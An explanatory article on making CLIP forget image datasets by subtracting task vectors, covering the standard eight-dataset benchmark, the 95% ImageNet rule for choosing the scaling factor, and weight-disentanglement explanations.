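# Machine unlearning by merging task vectors: making a CLIP model forget a dataset without retraining

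## What does it mean for CLIP to forget a dataset?

CLIP is a computer vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. It scores how well a picture and a piece of text match, which lets it sort pictures into categories that nobody specifically taught it, such as car models, road signs or types of land in satellite photographs. Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove something from a trained model, usually without retraining it from scratch. To make CLIP forget a dataset, researchers choose one it classifies reasonably well, change the model, and check that it now does badly on that dataset and about as well as before on other images. One way to change the model is to train a copy of CLIP further on the chosen dataset and subtract the resulting difference in weights, called the task vector, from the original model's weights.

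### How CLIP classifies images

A neural network's weights are the numbers, often many millions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps to reduce some measure of error.

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet. A batch of N pairs has N² possible combinations of an image and a caption, of which N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) of the N correct combinations and lowers it for the other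 N² − N. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

To classify a picture with the finished model, the user writes one caption for every possible class. "A photo of a {label}." is the usual template, with the class name in place of the label, and for satellite images "a satellite photo of a {label}." works better. The text encoder computes an embedding for each caption, the image encoder computes one for the picture, and the class with the most similar caption is the answer. In symbols, let u be the picture's embedding and v_c the caption embedding for class c, both scaled to length one. CLIP then assigns class c the probability

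p(c) = exp(s · u·v_c) / Σ_k exp(s · u·v_k),

where the sum runs over all the classes and s is a scale factor from training. This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model needs no labelled examples from the dataset in question. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That matched ResNet-50, an older network whose makers had trained it on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

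CLIP's accuracy depends partly on how the captions are worded. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet from the template alone, and another 3.5 from averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded captions per class. Low accuracy can therefore result from an image encoder that cannot tell the classes apart or from a poor match between the encoder and the captions.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP for 2,000 steps of 128 images each. They froze the caption embeddings, so only the image side could learn. Fine-tuning one of the smaller CLIP models on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, raised its accuracy on that dataset from 45.9% to 98.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 63.4% to 47.2%. Ordinary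 fine-tuning can therefore substantially reduce a model's accuracy on other datasets, even when it isn't meant to remove anything.

### Unlearning and the retrained reference

Research on unlearning began with privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. If someone exercises this right after a company has trained a model on their data, deleting the file does not change the model's weights.

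The standard definition, as set out by Yoon, Jun and No (2026) in *Position*, divides a training dataset D into a forget set F, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set R, which is everything else. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the resulting model resembles the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on R alone. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, two retrainings on the same data give slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models rather than individual sets of weights.

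Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. Approximate unlearning allows a gap. In one common version, M is the unlearned model, M_R is the retrained one, and for every set S of possible models

Pr[M ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M_R ∈ S] + δ,

with the same inequality holding when M and M_R change places. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. If both are zero the condition is exact unlearning again. As they grow, an observer with the model in hand has better odds of telling that it once trained on F. Many practical methods come with no such bound, and their developers check the resemblance by experiment.

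The simplest exact method is to retrain the model, as the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) notes. Other exact methods take less computation. One of them, which *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) credits to Bourtoule and colleagues, divides the training data into shards from the outset, so a deletion request requires retraining only on the shards that held the deleted examples. The developer must plan for this before training. Exact methods typically need a particular training procedure, and according to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), this rules them out for foundation models. CLIP is a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that others download already trained.

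Retraining CLIP without the unwanted data is possible in principle but hard to justify. Radford and colleagues ran 32 passes over 400 million image-text pairs, and their largest Vision Transformer (the network design used in the forgetting experiments) took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, or about 3,000 processor-days. Newer chips would shorten this, but the training would have to be repeated for every new deletion request. OpenAI also published CLIP's code and weights without the training pairs, so outside researchers cannot rerun the original training with some of the data left out. Fine-tuning is much smaller in scale. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned for 2,000 steps, which processed 256,000 images, counting repeats, compared with 12.8 billion in the original training, a ratio of one to 50,000.

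### Three requests behind the word "forget"

People who want a model to forget may be asking for quite different things, and what counts as success changes with the request.

Someone who wants CLIP to forget a dataset may want it to lose an ability. Ilharco and colleagues give the examples of making an image classifier stop recognising faces, or stop reading personal information from text in photographs. The aim is then low accuracy, including on new pictures of the same kind, since nobody could collect every face or document in advance.

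People may want the model to forget a single class and keep the neighbouring ones. For example, a satellite-image classifier would stop recognising airplanes but still tell a forest from a river. For an ordinary classifier, this request fits the standard definition of unlearning fairly well. If the forget set contains every training image of the class, a reference model retrained without those images will almost never predict that class, so a model that resembles the reference will also have low accuracy on it. CLIP, however, has no fixed list of classes, so a user can always write a caption for the missing one.

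Or they may want to remove the effect of particular training examples, as in the privacy cases, and then low accuracy is the wrong target. Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, report a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random tenth of the training images as the forget set. A model retrained without those images still classified 94.76% of them correctly, about the same as its 94.26% on the ordinary test images, because it had learned what cats and trucks look like from the other nine tenths. An unlearning method that lowered accuracy on the deleted images to 10% would be far from matching the retrained model.

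Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose separate words for these aims in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. "Untraining" removes the influence of the listed examples. "Unlearning" removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, so the result is compared with a model trained without any instance of that concept, listed or not. The two coincide when the listed examples include every instance. The Stanford Cars dataset is far from including every car, since it holds 16,185 photographs and CLIP's 400 million training images from the web surely include a great many others. A CLIP retrained without those photographs, if they were in its training data at all, would very probably still recognise most cars.

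Yoon and colleagues would use "unlearning" more strictly, only for the removal of a precisely specified set of training data. They point out that a model's failure on a set of test questions is no evidence that it matches a retrained one. They are writing about language models, but the point applies equally to images. Usage has so far been looser. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning by closeness to retraining, but lists the subtraction of task vectors among the methods for it.

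In the CLIP experiments, forgetting a dataset means losing an ability, so a model that has "forgotten" Cars has become bad at naming cars. Kim and colleagues describe the goal as making the model forget the knowledge associated with a specific dataset, and they judge it by accuracy on that dataset and on ImageNet. They compare against a retrained model only in their separate experiments on ordinary classifiers. The terms "forget set" and "retain set" therefore shift slightly in meaning. For CLIP, the forget set is a public benchmark that may or may not overlap with OpenAI's training data, and the retain set is ImageNet, which stands in for everything else the model can do.

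### The eight-dataset test

Ilharco and colleagues set up the test that later work on CLIP has followed. They make the model forget each of eight image datasets separately, starting from the original weights each time. Research on merging models usually uses the same eight datasets, as in *Twin-Merging* (2024) and *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026). The table lists them with the accuracy that Ilharco and colleagues measured for two CLIP models before any forgetting. The class counts come from Radford and colleagues, except SVHN's, which comes from *Twin-Merging*.

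| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Chance accuracy | ViT-B/32 before forgetting | ViT-L/14 before forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Cars, by make, model and year | 196 | 0.5% | 59.6% | 77.8% |
| DTD | Surface textures | 47 | 2.1% | 44.1% | 55.4% |
| EuroSAT | Land use, from satellite | 10 | 10% | 45.9% | 60.2% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 2.3% | 32.5% | 50.6% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 10% | 48.7% | 76.4% |
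| RESISC45 | Scenes from the air or space | 45 | 2.2% | 60.7% | 71.0% |
| SUN397 | Places and scenes | 397 | 0.3% | 63.2% | 68.3% |
| SVHN | House-number digits from Google Street View | 10 | 10% | 31.5% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet (retain set) | Objects, animals and other things | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.4% | 75.5% |

Chance accuracy is the accuracy expected from random guessing, or one divided by the number of classes. It averages about 4.7% over the eight forget sets but varies widely between them. A model with 10% accuracy on MNIST, which has ten classes, is doing no better than chance, while 10% on SUN397 is about forty times chance and means that the model still recognises a fair amount. A model can also score well below chance, but it can only avoid the right answer consistently if something in it still responds to what the right answer is.

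Before any unlearning, the smaller model misclassifies about two thirds of the house numbers and traffic signs. Radford and colleagues had already identified satellite images and traffic signs as weaknesses of zero-shot CLIP, and three of the eight datasets are of these kinds. For datasets like these, the experiments remove an ability that was only partial.

Some of the eight datasets are similar to each other. MNIST and SVHN both consist of digits, and EuroSAT and RESISC45 both consist of views from above. Some also overlap with the retain set, ImageNet. SUN397 has classes such as "church" and "tower", which are similar to things in ImageNet, and ImageNet has several classes of wheeled vehicle, which overlap with Cars. For SUN397 and Cars, a model therefore has to forget some knowledge while keeping rather similar knowledge.

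The three CLIP models in the test are all Vision Transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process the patches together. The letter gives the size, B for base and L for large, and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. ViT-B/32 thus divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches, ViT-B/16 into 196 and ViT-L/14 into 256. The large model also has 24 layers where the base models have 12. Kim and colleagues report these averages before any forgetting:

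| Model | Average over the eight forget sets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.13% | 63.33% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.49% | 68.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 65.19% | 75.54% |

Ilharco and colleagues obtained figures within half a percentage point of these in every case. The larger models start with higher accuracy, so they can lose more before reaching chance, about 60 points for ViT-L/14 compared with 43 for ViT-B/32. Under the conventional 95% rule, researchers subtract as much of the task vector as they can while the model keeps at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy.

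## How does subtracting a task vector make CLIP forget?

Training CLIP on a dataset moves its weights in a direction that makes it better at that dataset. Ilharco and colleagues found this direction by training a copy of CLIP on the dataset it should forget, which is the method's only training step. They then moved the original model's weights the opposite way. The model got worse at that dataset, often much worse, but lost only two or three points of accuracy on ImageNet.

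### Training a copy, then subtracting

Suppose the forget set is Stanford Cars. Ilharco and colleagues use the caption embeddings of the 196 car names as the model's last layer and keep them frozen while they train the copy. A new classification layer would have no counterpart in the original CLIP, so the subtraction couldn't include it. With the embeddings frozen, each weight in the copy corresponds to one in the original.

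They train the copy on labelled car photographs to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for each photograph is −log p(c), where p(c) is the probability the copy assigns to the correct class c. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, rises to 0.00001 over the first 200 steps and then falls until step 2,000. This training raises ViT-B/32's accuracy on Cars from 59.6% to 79.2%.

Write θ_pre for the original weights and θ_ft for the copy's weights. The task vector is the difference,

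τ = θ_ft − θ_pre,

with one entry for every weight in the model. An entry is positive where fine-tuning raised the weight and negative where it lowered it. Negation subtracts a multiple of this vector from the original:

θ_new = θ_pre − λτ.

At λ = 0 the model doesn't change. At λ = 1 the new model is as far from the original as the fine-tuned model is, but in the opposite direction. All three lie on a straight line in weight space, so Ilharco and colleagues describe negation as extrapolation from the fine-tuned model through the original and beyond it. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed. Subtraction works only between models with the same architecture, and in all their experiments the fine-tuned model also started from the same weights as the model they edited.

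A toy model with three weights shows the arithmetic. Its weights are (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) before fine-tuning and (0.70, −0.30, 0.10) after, so τ = (0.20, −0.10, 0.00). Each image is also three numbers. The model multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds the products, and it gets the image right if the total is above zero. One image in the forget set is (1, −1, −5), and one in the retain set is (1, 1, 2).

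| Model | Weights | Score, forget image | Score, retain image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Original (λ = 0) | 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.40, −0.15, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| λ = 1 | 0.30, −0.10, 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

Each unit of λ lowers the forget image's score by 0.3 but the retain image's by only 0.1. The model gets the forget image wrong once λ passes 2/3, but it would still get the retain image right until λ reaches 5.

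CLIP's outputs are not a simple weighted sum of its weights, but for a small enough step the same reasoning applies. If L is the loss on the forget set, then

L(θ_pre − λτ) ≈ L(θ_pre) − λ τ·∇L(θ_pre),

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. Fine-tuning went downhill, so τ·∇L is normally negative and the loss rises as λ grows. The steps in the CLIP experiments are not small, though. At λ = 1 the edit is as large as the whole fine-tuning run, and the approximation gives no guarantee that the loss keeps rising that far out, or that other abilities survive. That it mostly works is an experimental finding. (Linearised fine-tuning swaps the network for a version whose outputs really do change in straight lines, and it forgets considerably more.)

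### Choosing λ by the 95% rule

A larger λ almost always lowers forget accuracy further. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, call choosing λ by forget accuracy alone "degenerate", since it would always favour the largest value available. λ must also be limited by how well the model performs on what it should retain.

Ilharco and colleagues set that limit using ImageNet accuracy. They try 21 values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and keep the highest one at which the model retains at least 95% of its original accuracy. For ViT-B/32, which starts at 63.4%, the threshold is 60.2%. If accuracy were 60.8% at λ = 0.60 and 59.9% at λ = 0.65, they would use 0.60. Of the values that meet the threshold, the highest also produces the most forgetting, provided accuracy on the forget set falls steadily as λ increases. The search requires no further training, because trying each value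 takes only a subtraction and a test.

Researchers apply the threshold to held-out images but report accuracy on test images, so a selected model can fall slightly below it. The ViT-B/16 models that Kim and colleagues selected this way averaged 64.04% accuracy on ImageNet, which is 93.7% of the original 68.32%.

Small errors in λ probably matter little. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) applies the same kind of subtraction to backdoors, hidden patterns that an attacker plants in training images to trigger a chosen answer. Changing λ by up to 10% from its best value (10% is one grid step at λ = 0.5) had a negligible effect on how often the attack succeeded and a very minor one on ordinary accuracy.

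### The original results and their controls

Later work uses the 2022 results of Ilharco and colleagues as the baseline for merging. The table gives average accuracy over the eight forget sets, with ImageNet accuracy after the slash.

| Model | Original | Negated task vector | Random vector | Gradient ascent | Fine-tuned on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.3% / 63.4% | 24.0% / 60.9% | 45.7% / 61.5% | 2.7% / 0.3% | 90.2% / 48.2% |
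| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% / 68.3% | 21.3% / 65.4% | 53.1% / 66.0% | 1.9% / 0.7% | 92.5% / 58.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.8% / 75.5% | 19.0% / 72.9% | 60.9% / 72.9% | 3.9% / 16.3% | 94.0% / 72.6% |

Negation lowered accuracy on the datasets to be forgotten by 24.3 points for the smallest model, ViT-B/32, and 45.8 points for the largest, ViT-L/14. The larger models started with higher accuracy and also lost a larger share of it. If chance accuracy averages 4.7%, negation removed about 56% of ViT-B/32's above-chance accuracy and about 76% of ViT-L/14's.

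To test whether the direction of the subtraction matters, or whether any change of that size would do, Ilharco and colleagues replaced the task vector with random numbers scaled, layer by layer, to the same magnitude. Both edits left ViT-L/14 with 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, so their effects on the forget sets can be compared directly. The random vector lowered accuracy on those sets by 3.9 points, and the task vector lowered it by 45.8. When they plotted the whole range of λ, the random vector lowered forget and ImageNet accuracy together, in nearly a straight line towards zero. The task vector at first lowered forget accuracy much faster than ImageNet accuracy, which makes selective forgetting possible.

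Gradient ascent is the more obvious way to make a model forget. It uses the same training settings but raises the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. Accuracy on the forget set fell almost to zero, and in most cases so did accuracy on everything else. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, as Park and Cho note, so training keeps raising the loss long after the model has stopped recognising the forget set. The 16.3% ImageNet accuracy for ViT-L/14 is an average over eight models. Six ended below 5%, while the one trained against MNIST kept 67.0% and the one trained against SVHN kept 57.2%.

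This comparison favours negation, because its λ was tuned to protect ImageNet accuracy while gradient ascent ran at full strength. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues took weights part of the way along the line from the original model to the gradient-ascent model, and found even better trade-offs between forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than negation gave. The table therefore shows that unrestrained gradient ascent wrecks CLIP, but the appendix suggests that negating a fine-tuned model does not find the best direction for forgetting.

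Newer runs also show that the results depend heavily on when the ascent stops. Park and Cho ran it on three large CLIP-type models for ten passes over only 200 training images. Average accuracy on the unwanted datasets fell from 56.4% to 7.7%. ImageNet accuracy fell from about 70% to 55.7%, a serious loss but far from a collapse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from about 73% to 26.6%. A longer run lowered accuracy to 4.1% on the unwanted datasets, 28.1% on ImageNet and 3.6% on CIFAR-100.

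### Some datasets barely fade

The averages cover a very wide spread. These are the accuracies on each forget set that Ilharco and colleagues measured after negation:

| Forget set | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 50.7% | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| Cars | 36.0% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| RESISC45 | 31.7% | 26.5% | 19.7% |
| DTD | 27.8% | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| MNIST | 16.7% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
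| EuroSAT | 13.6% | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| GTSRB | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| SVHN | 7.7% | 6.4% | 6.7% |

After the SUN397 task vector is subtracted, all three models still pick the right scene from 397 options about half the time. Accuracy on traffic signs falls below 10% on all three. On the large model, SUN397, Cars and DTD together make up more than 70% of the remaining accuracy across the eight datasets. Several other entries are below chance, and the most striking is MNIST at 2.7%, where guessing would give 10%. An average of forget accuracies counts such a result as extra forgetting, even though a model must retain some ability to recognize digits to avoid the right one so consistently.

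Overlap with ImageNet explains little of the limited forgetting on SUN397 and Cars. These are also the two forget sets closest to ImageNet, so forgetting churches and minivans could lower accuracy on the ImageNet test that limits λ. Ilharco and colleagues checked this on ViT-L/14 by dropping all wheeled vehicles from the ImageNet test for Cars, and all structures and geological formations for SUN397. Accuracy after negation stayed at 32.0% on Cars and went from 50.8% to 48.1% on SUN397.

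They found that the accuracy a dataset gains from fine-tuning is a better predictor of how much it loses when they subtract the vector. Datasets that gain more tend to lose more. On ViT-L/14, SUN397 had the smallest gain of the eight datasets, 14.1 points, and also the smallest drop, 17.5. They guess that when the gain is small, the task vector points less clearly toward improvement, so its opposite points less clearly toward decline. The pattern is loose, though, since Cars gained only 15.0 points but lost 45.8.

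If the guess is right, negation is weakest on things the model already does well, which may be where people want it most. Ilharco and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend adding a vector from gradient ascent in such cases. They also tested negation on two abilities closer to real requests. CLIP became much worse at reading text in images, especially the bigger models, and its ImageNet accuracy changed little. Negation worked less well at making CLIP stop recognising celebrities, which they tested with close to a million pictures of around a thousand people. Fine-tuning had also brought only small gains on those pictures, which fits the pattern.

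### What a single point on the curve leaves out

λ sets the exchange rate between forgetting and damage, and that rate gets worse as λ grows. Park and Cho, whose main subject is carrying edits from one model to another, also measured ordinary negation at three fixed values of λ. They used four large CLIP-type models and the usual eight forget sets, and tested each edited model on CIFAR-100 as well as ImageNet. The table gives the average change in percentage points, from starting accuracies of 58.3% on the forget sets, 77.0% on CIFAR-100 and 71.5% on ImageNet.

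| λ | Forget set | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −22.0 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | −30.1 | −13.4 | −1.6 |
| 1.5 | −35.7 | −22.7 | −2.9 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers accuracy on the dataset to be forgotten by 22 points and accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 4. The next increase of 0.5 lowers accuracy on the forgotten dataset by only 8 points, and the one after that by fewer than 6, while each lowers CIFAR-100 accuracy by 9. Someone who wanted the model to keep recognizing everyday objects in small photographs, like those in CIFAR-100, would therefore choose a small λ.

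The 95% rule allows a loss of 3.6 points on ImageNet here, so on these averages all three values pass, including the one at which CLIP loses nearly 30% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100. In this experiment, ImageNet was a poor stand-in for the rest of what CLIP can do. The exact figures may not carry over to the models of Ilharco and colleagues, because Park and Cho fine-tuned through small low-rank add-ons instead of adjusting all the weights freely, and they tested on only ten images per class. Still, an ImageNet score close to the original is weak evidence that an edit has preserved the model's other abilities.

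The ImageNet score is an average over 1,000 classes, so a model that loses 5% of its accuracy may have become slightly worse at everything or completely lost about fifty classes. The rule does not distinguish between these cases. In the Cars experiment, the loss does not seem to be concentrated in the vehicle classes, since ImageNet accuracy after negation was 72.4% with them and 72.5% without them.

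A paper that reports only the λ chosen by the rule also gives just one point from a curve. The ranking of two methods can change between 99% and 90% retained accuracy, and results near 95% alone don't show whether it does. Even these results are not all at the same ImageNet accuracy. After negation, the large models of Ilharco and colleagues kept between 72.2% and 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, depending on the forget set, although the threshold was 71.7%. The 74.9% is for MNIST, where the search probably reached its maximum of λ = 1 before ImageNet accuracy fell close to the threshold. A one-point gap in forget accuracy between two methods is hard to interpret if they also differ by one point on ImageNet.

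### The result depends on how the copy was trained

Choosing λ takes little compute, but the vector it multiplies comes from a training run with many settings. Ilharco and colleagues used one training recipe throughout. They saw signs that the recipe mattered when they *added* task vectors to give a model new abilities. A higher learning rate made the results clearly worse, while changing only the random seed made little difference.

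Kim and colleagues tested how image distortions during fine-tuning affect forgetting. For each of the eight datasets, they fine-tuned 30 copies of ViT-B/32, varying how many random distortions each training image received (one to three) and how strong these were (on a scale from one to ten). They negated each resulting task vector separately. Forget accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points depending on these settings. That is a large range for a method whose average effect on this model is about 24 points, and few people would think of the distortions as part of an unlearning method.

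On Cars, which Kim and colleagues plot in detail, settings whose vectors made CLIP forget more also tended to reduce its ImageNet accuracy more. No single run achieved both the most forgetting and the highest ImageNet accuracy.

The standard approach is to train many copies and keep the best one, but this helps less than one might hope. The best single vectors of Kim and colleagues gave average forget accuracies of 23.63%, 20.64% and 19.17% on the three CLIP models, while Ilharco and colleagues had reached 24.0%, 21.3% and 19.0% without such a search. The training also differed in other ways, since Kim and colleagues froze the attention layers and trained for 30 to 100 passes over the data. The results differ more on individual datasets, in both directions. Kim and colleagues reduced accuracy on Cars with ViT-B/32 to 29.0%, compared with 36.0% for Ilharco and colleagues, but their accuracy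 on MNIST with ViT-L/14 fell only to 10.3%, about chance, compared with 2.7%.

Searching a larger pool of models does not guarantee better forgetting. Kim and colleagues repeated the selection on seven pools, built from different combinations of distortions, learning rates and other settings. The average forget accuracy of the best single vector in each pool, where lower is better, ranged from 21.19% in a pool of eight models to 24.05% in the largest pool, which had 64.

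Every candidate also needs its own search for λ, and the researcher then discards all but one of the copies. Kim and colleagues argue that the discarded copies contain useful information, because all of them learned the same dataset and differ only in incidental details of their training. They therefore keep all the copies and merge their task vectors into one before subtracting it.

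## Why does most of the model's other knowledge survive the subtraction?

CLIP uses the same weights for every image, so subtracting the Cars task vector changes how it processes photographs of dogs as well as cars. Yet ImageNet accuracy falls by only two or three points. The usual explanation is weight disentanglement, which means that moving the weights along one task's vector changes the outputs on that task's images but has little effect on the outputs on other images.

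### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the property for several tasks at once. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output for image x when its weights are θ. Each task t has a task vector τ_t, a multiplier α_t and a set of images D_t, and these sets must not overlap. The model is weight-disentangled if

f(x; θ_pre + Σ_t α_t τ_t) = Σ_t g_t(x; α_t τ_t) + g_0(x),

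where g_t is zero for every image outside D_t, and g_0 is zero for every image inside any of the sets. At most one term on the right can then be non-zero for a given image. For a car photograph it is the Cars term, which depends only on the Cars vector. For an image that belongs to none of the tasks it is g_0, which contains no task vector at all, so the output is the same as the original model's.

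Negation uses a single task vector with α = −λ, so the condition becomes f(x; θ_pre − λτ) = f(x; θ_pre) for every image outside the forget set. CLIP meets this only approximately, since its ImageNet accuracy falls a little.

The definition doesn't constrain the model's accuracy on the forget set, so a model can be disentangled without forgetting anything. Disentanglement affects forgetting indirectly, through the 95% rule, because a vector that lowers ImageNet accuracy less allows a larger λ. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mastering Task Arithmetic* that with no interference, the best λ for negation would be infinite.

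To measure the property, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take two tasks and compare the model's predictions with one vector applied and with both applied. The disentanglement error is

ξ(α_1, α_2) = Σ_{t=1,2} Pr[ŷ(x; θ_pre + α_t τ_t) ≠ ŷ(x; θ_pre + α_1 τ_1 + α_2 τ_2)],

where ŷ is the predicted class and x is a random image from task t. They estimated it from 2,048 test images per dataset, on a grid of 400 combinations of α_1 and α_2 between −3 and 3. For ViT-B/32 the error was low in a small region around the original weights, and it rose once both multipliers exceeded 1. Larger CLIP models had larger regions of low error. This is somewhat indirect evidence about negation, because it concerns pairs of fine-tuning datasets and not ImageNet.

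The property seems to come from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned Vision Transformers with random starting weights on the same eight datasets. A random model has no knowledge to remove, so they tested addition instead, adding the sum of the eight task vectors to the starting weights. The separate ViT-B/32 models averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own datasets, but the combined model got 5.5%, about the same as before any training. The disentanglement error was high for every pair of datasets they plotted.

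CLIP's kind of pre-training isn't essential. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels reached 54.9% after the same addition, compared with 75.5% for the CLIP model of that size.

### Is the effect just a linear one?

Fine-tuning might move CLIP's weights so little that its outputs change almost in a straight line. Near the original weights, the first-order expansion of the model is

f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ·∇f(x; θ_pre),

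where the gradient ∇f gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. If this were exact, subtracting λτ would change the output by −λτ·∇f, and an image would be unaffected whenever that product was zero. In the three-weight toy model, the retain image (1, 1, 2) lost 0.1 for each unit of λ. The image (1, 2, 2) would lose nothing, because 0.20 × 1 − 0.10 × 2 = 0, and its score would stay at 0.30 for any λ.

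Earlier researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning stays within this linear range. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CLIP as usual and then putting the task vector into the right-hand side of the expansion, which keeps only the linear part of its effect. If fine-tuning were linear, this version would perform about as well as the fine-tuned model. But it was clearly worse on the individual datasets, and adding all eight vectors gave an average accuracy of 57.1% on ViT-B/32 instead of 71.4%. The non-linear part of the change therefore contributes to what the model learns.

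With negation, the linear version did better. The table gives average accuracy on the forget sets, then ImageNet accuracy.

| Version of the model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0% / 60.7% | 19.2% / 64.6% | 18.0% / 72.5% |
| Linearised after fine-tuning | 14.8% / 60.3% | 10.8% / 64.8% | 12.1% / 71.8% |
| Linearised before fine-tuning | 10.9% / 60.8% | 11.3% / 64.8% | 7.9% / 72.5% |

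The two results are compatible. The linear version learned each dataset less well, which lowered its accuracy after addition, but its task vectors interfered with each other less. With all eight vectors added, the linear ViT-B/32 kept 81.9% of the accuracy it had with single vectors, and the ordinary one kept 76.5%. Negation doesn't require the model to be good at the forget set, so the weaker learning does little harm and the reduced interference helps.

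### Linearised fine-tuning

The last row of the table comes from linearised fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced CLIP's image encoder with its first-order expansion, then fine-tuned the expansion for the usual 2,000 steps. During training, the gradients at θ_pre stay fixed and only τ changes. This recovered most of the accuracy on individual datasets that was lost by linearising after fine-tuning, and interference stayed low.

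On ViT-B/32, linearised fine-tuning lowered forget accuracy after negation from 24.0% to 10.9%, with ImageNet accuracy at about 61% in both cases. Linearising the model after ordinary fine-tuning was enough to produce 9.2 points of that 13.1-point drop. On ViT-B/16, fine-tuning the linearised model brought no further improvement. The gain held up when Yoshida and colleagues later reran linearised fine-tuning and got forget accuracies of 11.8%, 8.8% and 8.3% on the three models.

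The drawback is that the edited model has to be run in its linear version rather than as an ordinary CLIP, because these results come from subtracting the vector inside that version. This means storing both the original weights and the task vector, and computing a derivative alongside every step of the network. According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, classifying an image usually takes two to three times as long, and training needs about twice the computation per gradient and twice the memory. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (Jin, Hou and colleagues, 2024), training a network with 222 million weights took 41 minutes with linearisation and just under 18 without.

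### When forget and retain images share features

Linearising the model does not by itself prevent interference. Yoshida and colleagues show that for two tasks A and B, a linearised model is disentangled only if τ_A·∇f(x_B) = 0 for the images of B, and the same holds with A and B swapped. They measured how far pairs of datasets are from meeting this condition by averaging the squared size of the two products. Cars and MNIST scored 4.1, while EuroSAT and RESISC45, which both contain images taken from above, scored 10.1. Visual similarity doesn't fully explain interference, though, because they also found that it was particularly severe between EuroSAT's satellite photographs and SVHN's house numbers.

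The mathematics of the linear version shows where interference comes from. After linearised fine-tuning, the change in the output for any image x is

Σ_ν β_ν k(x_ν, x), with k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where the sum runs over the training images x_ν and the β_ν are numbers set by training. Negation reverses this change and multiplies it by λ. An ImageNet picture is therefore affected to the extent that its gradient resembles those of the images in the forget set.

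Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that a linearised model can do task arithmetic if it represents each task using only components of its kernel k that vanish on the other tasks' images. They tested for this in ViT-B/32, with RESISC45 as the training task and Cars as the control, and found that the components were much stronger on RESISC45's aerial images than on the Cars images. This was an easy case because the two datasets have little in common.

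Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, describe the same problem in terms of features, meaning the columns of the network's weight matrices. They prove that the model is disentangled if two tasks rely on entirely separate columns and the linear approximation holds. If the tasks share a column, fine-tuning on one task changes that column and therefore the other task's output, so disentanglement is no longer guaranteed. Liu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation is rare in practice.

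As evidence that CLIP comes close to it, they show that the columns of its weight matrices are nearly at right angles to one another. This evidence is weak because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly at right angles, and randomly initialised networks are not disentangled.

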